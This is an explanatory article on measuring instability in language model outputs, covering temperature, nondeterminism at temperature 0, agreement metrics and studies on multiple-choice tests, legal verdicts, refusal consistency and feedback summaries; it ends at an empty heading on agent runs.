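# Measuring instability in language model outputs

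## What instability means for a language model

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Instability is a change in a stated property of a model's output when nothing that should affect that property has changed. In the most obvious case, a user asks the same question, word for word, on two different days and gets opposite answers. Other cases are harder to spot, such as two paragraphs of one reply that contradict each other, or a confident answer that becomes tentative because the user moved a comma.

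Researchers study instability under several names, which they use inconsistently. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *Consistency in Language Models* and found that "consistency" has no agreed definition and that some of the definitions in use contradict each other. "Self-consistency" is even more confusing because, as the reading guide *Self-Consistency & Contradiction* explains, it names both a property (a model's answers agree with each other) and a technique in which a developer samples many answers and keeps the most common one. The technique can raise the score of a model whose answers constantly conflict, so a good result from it is not evidence that the model has the property.

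### Why the same prompt can give different text

Language models read and write text in tokens. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025), a review of psychological research on language models, defines a token as a word, part of a word or a symbol. The model takes in the prompt (the text a user or developer supplies) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A step called sampling then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The software adds this token to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Each token affects the probabilities of those that follow, so an unlikely draw in the first few words can change the whole answer.

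The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable tokens. If a token has probability *p* at temperature 1, then at temperature *T* its probability is *p* raised to the power 1/*T*, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. For example, if the only two tokens are "No" at 80% and "Yes" at 20% at temperature 1, their probabilities become about 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5, and about 67% and 33% at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding. This makes the output almost perfectly repeatable, but *QUIVER* (2026), a framework for tracing variation through systems built from several models, lists ways the provider's hardware and scheduling can still change the result.

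Some models no longer let users set the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature as unsupported for Claude Opus 4.7. For Claude Sonnet 5, it warns that requests that include a temperature will go through, but the value will have no effect. A researcher may therefore wrongly believe that she is running a model at temperature 0.

A run is one complete execution of a model on a prompt or task, with nothing carried over from earlier attempts. For a chat question, a run is one answer. For an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser, a run covers every step from the instruction to the end. Ten runs are ten samples from one model, so they should not be counted as ten independent sources. Lin warns that studies that treat a thousand completions as a thousand participants get margins of error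 that are far too narrow.

### The two choices behind every measure

Suppose a language model answers the question "Is cooked rice safe to eat after a night on the kitchen counter?" in ten separate runs. The right answer is no, because bacteria in the rice can produce a toxin that survives reheating. All ten outputs open with "No", but four add that reheating will not make the rice safe, three say that thorough reheating will, and three don't mention reheating. Six outputs contain a hedge, a word or phrase that signals doubt, such as "probably". The other four contain a booster, which signals certainty, such as "definitely".

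Whether this model is stable depends on which property of its ten outputs a researcher measures, so choosing that property is the first step in designing any measure of instability. The answer is stable, since all ten runs say "No". The logical relation between statements is not. Seven outputs mention reheating, and four of them each contradict the other three, so 12 of the 21 possible pairs are contradictory. The expressed certainty also varies, splitting six to four across the ten outputs.

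The choice of what to measure can hide a change even when the property sounds simple. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compared to What?* that a model's probability for an answer can fall from 0.95 to 0.85 while the answer stays the same. Counting changed answers would miss this shift with greedy decoding or only one run per prompt. Enough runs at temperature 1 would reveal it, because the model would give that answer in roughly 17 of 20 runs instead of 19.

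A person or a program also has to identify the property in the text. For a "yes" or a "no", a few lines of code are enough. For longer outputs, researchers mostly use an entailment classifier or a model judge. An entailment classifier is a model that labels whether one text implies another, contradicts it, or neither. Given "reheating will not make it safe" and "reheat it until it steams and it is safe", it should return "contradiction". A model judge is a language model that scores or labels another model's outputs according to written instructions, such as "does this reply advise the user to eat the rice?" Both tools make mistakes, and a judge that samples its own tokens adds some instability to the measurement. Careful users compare a batch of the judge's labels with labels from people before relying on it, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) did in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large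 Language Models*.

The second choice is what to hold fixed. In the imaginary runs everything stayed fixed except the run itself. Other comparisons let more vary:

| What stays fixed | What changes | With the rice question |
|---|---|---|
| The identical prompt, the settings and the model version | Only the run | Ask ten times, each time from fresh |
| The meaning of the prompt | Its wording or layout | "Can I eat cooked rice that sat out all night?" |
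| The facts of an ongoing conversation | The messages exchanged so far | Ask again twenty messages later, or reply "Are you sure?" |
| The prompt | The model version | Ask the March release and the September release |

Lin uses established terms from psychology for the top two rows. Test–retest reliability is stability under the identical prompt, and parallel-forms reliability is stability across equivalent prompts. Engineers tend to call these consistency and robustness. Lin also includes internal consistency, which is how well answers to several different items about one trait agree.

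Each row has its own source of error. People judge whether two prompts are equivalent, and they can be wrong. For example, "my toddler ate rice that sat out all night" adds a toddler to the question. In a conversation, the model's earlier answer is part of the text it conditions on, and Lin notes that this creates pressure to agree with that answer, whatever produced it. Repeating an answer within one chat is therefore weaker evidence of stability than giving the same answer in fresh runs. When versions are compared, a provider can replace the model without changing its name. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, guard against this by logging which model served each request and aborting the experiment if it changes. They also freeze the list of test questions and the grading procedure, since a change in either could be mistaken for a change in the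 model.

The same issues arise in measurement generally. The US standards institute NIST distinguishes repeatability, the agreement between measurements under the same conditions, from reproducibility, the agreement under changed conditions. Its *TN 1297* (1994) holds that a statement of reproducibility is valid only if it specifies what changed. The conditions that stay the same must be specified too. In the vocabulary of the JCGM, the international committee for guides in metrology, a condition counts as a repeatability condition only relative to a specified set (entry 2.20, *repeatability condition of measurement*). NIST also objects to attaching numbers to qualitative terms. It rejects "the precision is 2 µΩ" but accepts a standard deviation of 2 µΩ under repeatability conditions. By the same rule, a result should be reported as "the answer changed on 12% of 200 questions after a rewording"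 rather than "the model's instability is 12%".

### The noise floor

The noise floor is how often the output changes when a researcher repeats the identical prompt. The effect of any other change has to be clearly larger than this. Suppose 100 fresh runs of the rice question give 94 "No"s and 6 "Yes"es, so 6% of runs depart from the usual answer. If the researcher then rewords the question and 7 runs in 100 depart from it, the rewording probably had no effect, but if 30 do, it had one. Ten runs would be too few to measure this floor, because a model that gives "Yes" 6% of the time will produce ten straight "No"s a little more than half the time.

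A floor applies to one property under one set of conditions. In the ten runs imagined earlier, the answer never varied but the expressed certainty varied a lot, so the floor for certainty can't be inferred from the floor for the answer. Chen and colleagues describe the floor at temperature 0 as the variation that remains once the obvious source of randomness is off, and caution that it can't be assumed to hold for products that run at higher temperatures.

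Repetition alone may be too lenient a baseline when the researcher has edited the prompt. Yang and colleagues give the example of a medical question where swapping the patient's gender changes the model's answer. The model may have responded to gender, or any edit of that size might have changed the answer. They therefore want a second baseline, an edit that preserves the meaning and changes about as many tokens as the swap did. Chen and colleagues use "floor" for variation under both rewording and repetition, while van Nuenen and Sachdeva use it only for repetition. The narrower use is more helpful because it separates randomness in sampling from sensitivity to wording.

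### Error, new information, wording and ambiguity

A model can be perfectly stable and wrong. If all ten runs had said that the rice was safe, the answer would have been just as stable, and somebody might have become ill. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, report that a small model named various planets when they asked for the largest one in different words. After they compressed the model, its answers became more consistent, but it settled on "the largest planet is the sun". Metrologists would call this systematic error, the part of the error that remains after averaging over endless repetitions, and repetition cannot reveal it. When a question has a single correct answer and two runs disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but agreement doesn't show whether they are right. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*,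 therefore score an agent's consistency separately from its accuracy.

A model should sometimes change its answer when given new information. If the user adds that the rice spent the night in the fridge, "No" should become "Yes". The last clause of the definition excludes this case, since something that should affect the answer has changed. But people disagree about what should affect an answer. "Are you sure?" contains no information about rice, while "My sister, who inspects restaurants, says it's fine" contains a little. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva face the same problem with moral dilemmas. When the narrator adds that they had reacted that way before, a harsher verdict might be a fair update or a response to rhetoric, and counting changed verdicts doesn't distinguish the two. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their own method, which detects whether a model is especially sensitive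 to a patient's gender but not whether it should be.

"Throw it out" and "bin the rice" differ in every word but give the same advice. This difference would count as instability under a measure that compares strings, which is one reason researchers moved from matching tokens to comparing meanings, as Novikova and colleagues recount. Whether variation in wording is harmless depends on the property being measured. If a program reads the reply and accepts only the exact word "No", then wording is the property, and "Nope" is a failure. Someone who asks for twenty café names wants them to vary.

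Some questions have no single right answer. "Was I wrong to throw out my flatmate's rice without asking?" may get "yes" in six runs and "no" in four, and a group of thoughtful people might split in much the same way. A model that gives inconsistent answers to a plain factual question could produce the same six-to-four split, and no statistic computed from the outputs can distinguish the two cases. Distinguishing them requires outside evidence, such as whether people also disagree or whether the question omits a detail that would settle it. A single answer that set out both sides would serve the user better than a "yes" or "no" that varies between runs, but the variation at least reflects the lack of a single right answer.

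### Why "the model seems anxious" is not a measurement

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI, describes measurement as a sequence of steps that starts with a broad idea, defines it explicitly in terms of observable things, then develops an instrument, and only then produces numbers. "The model seems anxious" is still only a broad idea. It doesn't specify a property, so one observer may have noticed apologies, another a string of caveats, and a third may read the same reply as merely careful. Without a comparison to the model's usual replies, nobody knows whether it is writing any differently, and without a rate, nobody knows how often the behavior occurs. The observers cannot check each other's judgments because none of them has said what would show a judgment to be wrong.

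Borrowing a questionnaire from human psychology does not solve this problem. Lin argues that a model can consistently endorse "I worry about the future" without anyone knowing what the endorsement refers to, because anxiety in people presupposes a persisting self and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has established either for current models. Counting hedges per hundred words over twenty fresh runs, with and without an angry message from the user, gives a less interesting result, but a second observer can repeat the measurement and check whether the number is the same.

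## Agreement between repeated short answers

A program can check for exact matches between very short outputs, such as the letter chosen in a multiple-choice test or the party that should win a lawsuit. To measure their stability, a researcher sends the same prompt several times and counts how often the answers match. Many researchers set the temperature to 0 first, but the text often still varies.

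### Why output varies at temperature 0

Computers store most of the numbers inside a language model in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. This rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1230 + 4 rounds to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1230 + 8 rounds to 1240. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, includes a test that adds the same eight numbers, whose true total is zero, in 10,000 shuffled orders and produces 102 different totals.

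In some operations on a GPU (the type of chip that runs most language models), a sum is split among many cores and the order of addition depends on which core finishes first. Generating text with a language model normally uses none of these operations, so they don't normally explain why the order varies between runs, although this is a popular explanation. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU, the results matched to the last digit every time.

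The order in which numbers are added depends on other users' requests. To save time, a server processes many users' prompts together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The kernels, small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, may split a long sum differently for small and large batches, which can change how the result is rounded. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different token probabilities when the server is quiet and when it is busy. This usually has no effect on the text, but if two tokens are almost tied for most probable, it can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the text may then differ.

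Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B. It got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The company then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 responses were identical.

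Developers have since added this fix to SGLang and vLLM, two free programs for running language models on a server. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests in which 50 trials with varying batches gave up to 18 distinct outputs in SGLang's normal mode and always one in its deterministic mode. The deterministic mode was about 34% slower on average, and LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the equivalent feature is still in beta and off by default. An earlier version of vLLM needed Nvidia's H100-class chips or newer, but the feature now also runs on some older Nvidia chips and some from AMD and Intel. The developers have tested it on several dozen open models.

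Only the server's operator can turn these modes on, so a researcher who reaches a model over the internet depends on the provider's choice. When two answers are nearly tied, deterministic software returns the same one each time the prompt is repeated, but they remain nearly tied, so a small edit to the prompt may still switch the answer.

SGLang can reproduce a run even at higher temperatures if the user supplies a seed, a number that fixes the random draws. Running one prompt ten times with the same seed would then give the same answer ten times, so measuring how much the answers vary requires a different seed for each run.

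### Scoring repeated answers

Queens is part of New York City, so all 1,000 Feynman texts agree about the city of his birth even though they differ as strings. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) defines two measures that distinguish these kinds of agreement. Both are versions of the total agreement rate, the share of questions in a test on which all N runs match. TARr@N compares the raw text, so one changed character counts as a disagreement. TARa@N compares the answers that a program extracts from the text, so "The answer is a)" matches "a) is the answer". A model could score 100% on TARa@10 and 0% on TARr@10 in the same test.

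Total agreement on a single question records only whether all the answers match. Suppose a model answers a four-option question ten times and gives A seven times, B twice and C once. The answers are not in total agreement, and nine As and one B would not be either. Three other measures keep more of the detail.

The share of the commonest answer is 7/10, or 0.70. It estimates how often somebody who asks once will get the model's usual answer.

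Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of runs that give the same answer. If ten runs give seven As, two Bs and one C, they form 45 pairs. The As make 21 matching pairs, the Bs make one and the C makes none, so pairwise agreement is 22/45, or 0.49. In general, if *n*ᵢ of the N runs give option *i*, pairwise agreement is the sum of *n*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − 1) over all options, divided by N(N − 1). It is the measure to use when two people with the same facts should get the same answer, because it estimates how often they would.

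Normalised entropy measures how evenly the answers are spread over the options. It helps a researcher see whether a model alternates between two answers or gives many different ones. It equals −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ divided by ln K, where *p*ᵢ is the share of runs that give option *i* and K is the number of options. An option that never appears contributes zero to the sum. For example, if three of four options have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, they contribute 0.250, 0.322 and 0.230. The sum is 0.802, and dividing it by ln 4, or 1.386, gives 0.58.

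| Runs giving A, B, C, D | All ten agree? | Share of commonest answer | Pairwise agreement | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 9, 1, 0, 0 | No | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| 7, 3, 0, 0 | No | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| 7, 2, 1, 0 | No | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | No | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| 5, 5, 0, 0 | No | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

The measures can rank two questions in opposite orders. An even split between A and B is less stable than the 7–2–1 split when measured by the share of the most common answer, but more stable when measured by normalised entropy, because the answers fall on only two options.

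These numbers also depend on details that researchers have to report with them. Total agreement becomes less likely as the number of runs grows. If a model gives its usual answer 95% of the time, ten runs will all match about 60% of the time and twenty runs only about 36%, so TARa@10 and TARa@20 aren't comparable. Normalised entropy depends on the number of options, K. A 7–3 split has a normalised entropy of 0.44 with four options and 0.88 with two. The result also depends on whether K counts the options on offer or only those that appeared. In the worked example, setting K to three instead of four would raise the result from 0.58 to 0.73.

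Averaging over a whole test can hide where the instability is. One model might give its usual answer 90% of the time on every question, while another always gives the same answer on 80% of the questions and splits evenly between two answers on the rest. Both would have an average share of 0.90, but the first would have a TARa@10 of about 35% and the second about 80%. Only with the second could a user set aside a minority of questions as unreliable.

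### Multiple-choice tests

Atil and colleagues tested five models that date from 2024 or earlier: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3, and Mixtral-8x7B. Their rates are history by now, but few other studies show the gap between raw and parsed agreement so clearly. They took eight sets of multiple-choice questions from two standard benchmarks, set the temperature to 0, fixed the seed and ran each set ten times. They did this once with the bare questions and once with a few solved examples in the prompt. GPT-4o's results with solved examples ranged widely:

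| Questions | TARa@10 (parsed answer) | TARr@10 (raw text) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a set of directions leads back to the start | 99.6% | 46.0% |
| Picking a humorous edit of a band or film name | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| High-school European history | 81.2% | 9.1% |
| Professional accounting | 66.7% | 4.6% |
| College mathematics | 50.0% | 0.0% |

On the humorous names questions, GPT-4o never produced identical text in all ten runs, but it picked the same option every time on 95% of them. On college mathematics, its chosen option changed between runs on half of the questions. Mixtral was less consistent in mathematics, picking the same option in all ten runs on only 7% of questions.

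Changing answers also make test scores unreliable. On some tasks, a model's accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between its best and worst run. Atil and colleagues also calculated an upper bound, which counts a question as correct if any of the ten runs got it right, and a lower bound, which counts it only if all ten did. For GPT-4o on college mathematics, the bounds were 88% and 44% and the median accuracy was 69%, though no single run scored as high as 88% or as low as 44%. So 44 of the 100 questions were right on some runs and wrong on others. The answer changed on 50 questions, so the other six must have varied only among wrong options.

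Agreement fell as outputs got longer, in both the raw text and the parsed answers. This fits the batching explanation, because every extra token is another chance for a near tie between candidates to resolve differently. However, when the prompt included solved examples, models also tended to be less accurate where they wrote more, so the longer outputs may simply come from harder questions. Atil and colleagues suggest limiting output length, but this correlation doesn't show how much that would help.

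They also ran the smaller Llama 3 model on their own GPUs without the optimisations that servers use for speed, and its output became fully repeatable. At the time they could only speculate about why the hosted models' output varied. Thinking Machines Lab's experiment later gave much firmer support to their guess about batching.

The parsed figures depend on a program with many hand-written rules, and Atil and colleagues acknowledge that repeating the experiment might not reproduce their exact numbers as a result. One entry in their results looks wrong. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on the humorous names task, without solved examples, raw agreement is 97.2% and parsed agreement is 95.6%. Identical texts should yield identical answers, so parsed agreement should never be lower than raw agreement. Either the parser failed on some of the texts or the table contains an error.

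### Verdicts on legal questions

A legal verdict may follow a page of argument, far more text than the few words that often precede a multiple-choice letter. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) collected 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one of the three judges dissented. They had OpenAI's o1 model condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with changed names and no hint of the outcome. Then they asked three models which party should win, 20 times each at temperature 0. The models first wrote out their reasoning, then named the winner in response to a second request.

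Blair-Stanek and Van Durme call a question unstable for a model if even one of the model's 20 verdicts differs from the rest. By this standard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%, with margins of error of about three to four percentage points. These figures equal 100% minus TARa@20. The measure is strict because a question with 19 verdicts for one party and one for the other counts the same as a question split ten to ten, although pairwise agreement is 0.90 in the first case and 0.47 in the second. For GPT-4o and Gemini, disproportionately many of the unstable questions had nearly unanimous verdicts, so a lawyer who asked either model the same question twice would get opposite advice less often than the 43% and 50% suggest.

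The same study gives a reason not to treat temperature as a measure of instability. On a sample of 50 questions, o1 was unstable on 14 (28%, plus or minus 12 points). That is probably lower than GPT-4o's rate at temperature 0, even though OpenAI fixed o1's temperature at 1, which should make its answers vary more. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that o1's longer reasoning may lead it to the same conclusion more often, but they couldn't test this on a closed model. Temperature has less effect when a model arrives at one answer with very high probability.

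Most of the instability seems specific to each model. Only 24 questions were unstable for all three models, compared with the 11 or 12 expected if the models' instabilities were unrelated, and the correlations between the models' stability scores were between 0.12 and 0.18. The dataset can't show how much legal ambiguity contributes, because judges had disagreed on every case in it and there was no comparison set of unanimous decisions. For the same reason, the rates can't be applied to routine legal questions.

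A legal expert also compared pairs of answers in which the same model gave opposite verdicts, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in how they weighed the arguments. In a free-speech case about commercial activity, for example, the law allowed a restriction only if it was no more extensive than necessary. In the models' answers, the restriction passed this test in some runs and failed it in others.

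Such disagreement may be reasonable among judges, but it is worse in a tool that somebody consults only once. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare the models to a Virginia judge who lost his post for tossing a coin in a custody case. A user who reads one run sees a competent argument for one side, with no sign that another run would have argued for the other. Picking the most stable model doesn't solve the problem. Claude was much more stable than GPT-4o but no more accurate. Its verdicts matched the court's 53% of the time, compared with 54% for GPT-4o.

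### Refusals

Deciding whether a reply is a refusal takes more interpretation than reading a letter or a party's name, because a model can decline, help fully or give limited help with warnings. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested four small open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on 876 harmful requests from two public collections. Each model received every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as refusing, partly complying or complying.

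Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the share of a request's 20 labels that match the most common one. Although the index averaged between 0.938 and 0.965 across the four models, 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model, received more than one label. Larsen calls this percentage a flip rate, even though the prompt stays the same. Between 7% and 12% of requests had an index below 0.8, Larsen's threshold for calling a request unstable.

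Since the 20 runs mix four temperatures, none of these figures is a noise floor for a model at one setting. Larsen also reports the share of requests with mixed labels over the five runs at each temperature:

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

A benchmark that reported only average compliance would not show this change, and it would rate temperature 1, the highest setting, as the safest. The models complied least often there, in 3.0% of responses, even though their labels were less stable than at temperature 0. Larsen suspects that some of the responses at temperature 1 were too incoherent to help anybody.

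Much of the variation was between refusing and partly helping. Averaged over the models, 24.9% of requests received mixed labels across all 20 runs, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, so in more than half of the unstable cases the model never fully complied. Larsen also sorted the requests by keyword and found an average index of 0.990 for self-harm, 0.862 for hacking and 0.568 for copyright. It's debatable whether reproducing a copyrighted passage is harmful in the way the other requests are, and including 112 such requests makes the models' refusals look less stable than they would on a list of plainly dangerous requests.

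The judge also added instability. Larsen found requests where a model produced identical text in all five runs at temperature 0, so any difference in labels came from the judge. The judge gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 such requests for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. So at least 9 of the 81 requests on which Qwen 2.5 appeared unstable at temperature 0 were false alarms. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the rest of Qwen 2.5's responses, it could account for around 50 of the 81, although nine cases are too few for a firm estimate.

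The share of requests with mixed labels also depended on the judge. Over the 20 runs, 32% of the requests to Llama 3.1 8B received mixed labels with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, against 27% with Claude 3.5 Haiku judging the same responses. Larsen had left Claude at its default temperature of 1, which probably made its labels less consistent. Before attributing any instability to the model, a researcher could measure the judge's own inconsistency by setting it to temperature 0, where the provider allows it, and having it label a batch of identical texts several times.

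## Agreement between repeated long answers and agent runs

A judge can sort refusals into three labels, but most long outputs can't be labeled this way. If a shop manager asks a model for the main complaints in a month of customer emails, one run may list "late deliveries" and the next "parcels arriving after the promised date". Exact matching would count this difference in wording as a change.

A single similarity score for the two whole answers would avoid that mistake, but a low score wouldn't show whether the complaints, their order or the number of emails behind each one had changed. A more informative method splits each answer into items, matches the items by meaning and measures what remains unmatched.

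### Matching items by meaning

*Same Feedback, Different Answer* (Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi, 2026) applied this method to customer-support feedback. Each output was a ranked list of themes, with a name, a count of the feedback records that mentioned it, a short summary and up to five example records for each theme.

To compare two lists, the software converted each theme name into an embedding, a long row of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of names, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Two themes could match only if their similarity was at least 0.82, and each theme could match only one theme in the other list. The software chose the pairing with the most matches and broke ties by highest total similarity. The one-to-one rule stops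 a vague theme such as "problems with the app" from matching three specific ones.

Theme churn is the share of themes across both lists that have no match. If the lists have *K*₁ and *K*₂ themes and *M* pairs match, churn equals 1 − 2*M*/(*K*₁ + *K*₂). For example, two lists of five themes with two matching pairs have a churn of 1 − 4/10, or 0.6.

Bagal and colleagues' other main measures apply only to themes that matched. Volume disagreement is the difference between a theme's two counts divided by the larger count, averaged over the matched themes. For example, if "late deliveries" has 40 records in one run and 50 in the other, its disagreement is 10/50, or 0.2. If "rude staff" has 3 and 6, its disagreement is 0.5, and the average is 0.35. Rank instability is (1 − *τ*)/2, where *τ* is Kendall's rank correlation, a standard measure of how well two orderings agree. Without ties, this is the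 share of pairs of matched themes that appear in opposite orders in the two lists. Rank instability can't be calculated with fewer than two matched themes.

Churn can exaggerate small differences when the question asks for a short list. If a theme slips from third place to fourth, it drops out of a top-three list, and neither it nor its replacement has a match in the other answer. That single swap produces a churn of 0.33, the same as if the model had left out a major complaint.

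### How much summaries of customer feedback change

Bagal and colleagues gave eight models the same 100 feedback records and asked for the top five reasons customers wrote in, the top three pain points, and the most important feature requests. They ran each question ten times at the providers' default settings, calculated churn for every pair of valid runs, and averaged the results over the three questions.

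| Model | Valid outputs, of 30 | Theme churn | Volume disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 29 | 0.616 | 0.116 |
| GLM 5.2 | 27 | 0.657 | 0.152 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25 | 0.669 | 0.108 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 | 0.706 | 0.082 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 28 | 0.715 | 0.249 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 14 | 0.817 | 0.167 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 29 | 0.854 | 0.136 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30 | 0.877 | 0.128 |

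Even Fable, the most stable model, left about three in five themes unmatched from one run to the next. Bagal and colleagues excluded GLM, Opus and Qwen from the ranking because each had fewer than nine valid outputs on at least one question. An output was valid if it followed the required format and cited only real records. Churn does not measure how often a model fails to produce a valid output, though users would notice if their reports sometimes failed to appear.

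The differences between neighbouring models are less certain than reporting them to three decimal places implies. Bagal and colleagues later ran Fable another ten times per question on the same 100 records, this time sending one request at a time, and its churn fell from 0.616 to 0.552. That change is much larger than the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi. Ten runs yield 45 pairs, but each run appears in nine of them, so they provide less evidence than 45 independent pairs would.

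In all these runs, the model had to invent its categories. To find out how much that mattered, Bagal and colleagues used Opus 4.8 throughout and compared three ways of analysing 1,000 records. In the first, the model read all the records in a single call. In the second, it analysed ten batches of 100 separately and a final call combined the results. In the third, an agent looked up themes in a stored taxonomy, a fixed set of categories to which software had already assigned the records. Churn was 0.765 with the single call, 0.841 with the batches and 0.104 with the taxonomy.

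Breaking the job into smaller parts therefore didn't help by itself. Telling the model to use standard labels, keep category boundaries fixed and break ties by rule wasn't enough either. The single-call and batch versions both used a prompt with these instructions. It had the lowest churn of the three prompts that Bagal and colleagues tried, but its average over the two versions was still 0.803. The taxonomy also reduced volume disagreement from 0.244 to zero, which is less surprising because the agent retrieved its counts from the stored assignments instead of estimating them again. The example records the agent cited still changed about as much as those from the single call.

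The taxonomy might also have moved some of the instability into the choice of categories, which the study didn't measure. Bagal and colleagues acknowledge that rebuilding the taxonomy could produce different categories. They also didn't test whether the categories were good, and a company that kept using a poor set would get consistent but poor reports every month.

The matching threshold has a large effect on measured churn. When Bagal and colleagues rescored the same outputs from Fable's second batch of 100-record runs, lowering the threshold to 0.76 reduced churn from 0.552 to 0.357, and raising it to 0.90 increased churn to 0.812. The taxonomy agent, in a version that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, stayed at 0.148 on 1,000 records throughout because its stored theme names recurred almost word for word. Fable had higher churn than the agent at every threshold tested, but whether it changes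 "more than half" of its themes depends on which reasonable threshold is used. The reported sweep covers only Fable and the agent, so it doesn't show whether the eight models would rank in the same order at other thresholds.

Rank instability is the easiest of these measures to misread because it can only be calculated for pairs of runs with at least two matching themes. On 1,000 records, Fable's rankings appeared twice as stable as the taxonomy agent's (0.015 against 0.030), but Fable's score covers only 72 of its 135 pairs, while the agent's covers all 109. In 24 of Fable's pairs, no themes matched at all. The themes that do match are probably the most prominent ones, whose order is the easiest to repeat. A rank score therefore needs to appear next to the number of pairs used to calculate it.

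### Whether automatic scores agree with people

Cosine similarity only approximates a person's judgment of whether two texts mean the same thing. In *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how well such scores match that judgment. They took 100 prompts, half of them questions about short stories and half real messages from chatbot users, and generated ten answers to each with one of three small open models. They recruited 2,976 people to rate pairs of answers from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (completely equivalent). At least five people rated each pair, and Wu and colleagues dropped the highest and lowest ratings before averaging the rest.

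They compared these ratings with four automatic scores. BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and phrases, while BERTScore and the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) compare embeddings. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if a score ranks the pairs in the same order as people do and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Across all pairs, the correlation was 0.75 for USE, 0.74 for BLEU, 0.73 for ROUGE and 0.71 for BERTScore.

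Surprisingly, counting shared words did as well as comparing embeddings. The answers averaged about 53 tokens, and two short answers to a question about a story often share most of their words if they agree. This result is therefore weak evidence that word counts would work for long reports, where there are many more ways to phrase the same point.

The scores mostly agreed less with people's judgments on real users' messages than on the story questions. USE's correlation with those judgments fell from 0.91 to 0.70 for Llama's answers and from 0.82 to 0.68 for Gemma's. For Mistral's answers, it was low on both, at 0.53 and 0.51. A research team that validated its similarity score on comprehension questions could overestimate how well it works on the prompts people send.

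Wu and colleagues also averaged the similarities over all ten answers to get one consistency score per prompt. The best automatic scores then correlated at about 0.8 with the human ones, and USE did better than semantic entropy, which measures how widely answers spread over different meanings. A weighted combination of 16 statistics based on the model's token probabilities did about as well as USE and doesn't require repeated answers. But Wu and colleagues fitted its weights to the human ratings, and many commercial models don't expose the probabilities it needs.

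They conclude that automatic scores are imperfect enough that researchers should use human ratings more often. A correlation of 0.8 may be good enough to find the prompts with the least consistent answers. But it doesn't justify a particular cut-off, because even if a score ranks every pair correctly, the cut-off between "same" and "different" could be in the wrong place. To choose a cut-off such as 0.82, researchers could ask people which pairs of theme names describe the same complaint, then pick the value that misclassifies the fewest pairs.

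Human ratings are noisy too. When Wu and colleagues showed 20 people pairs of identical answers, 17 rated them completely equivalent, but the other three gave ratings of 4, 3 and 0.

### Success and failure in repeated agent runs

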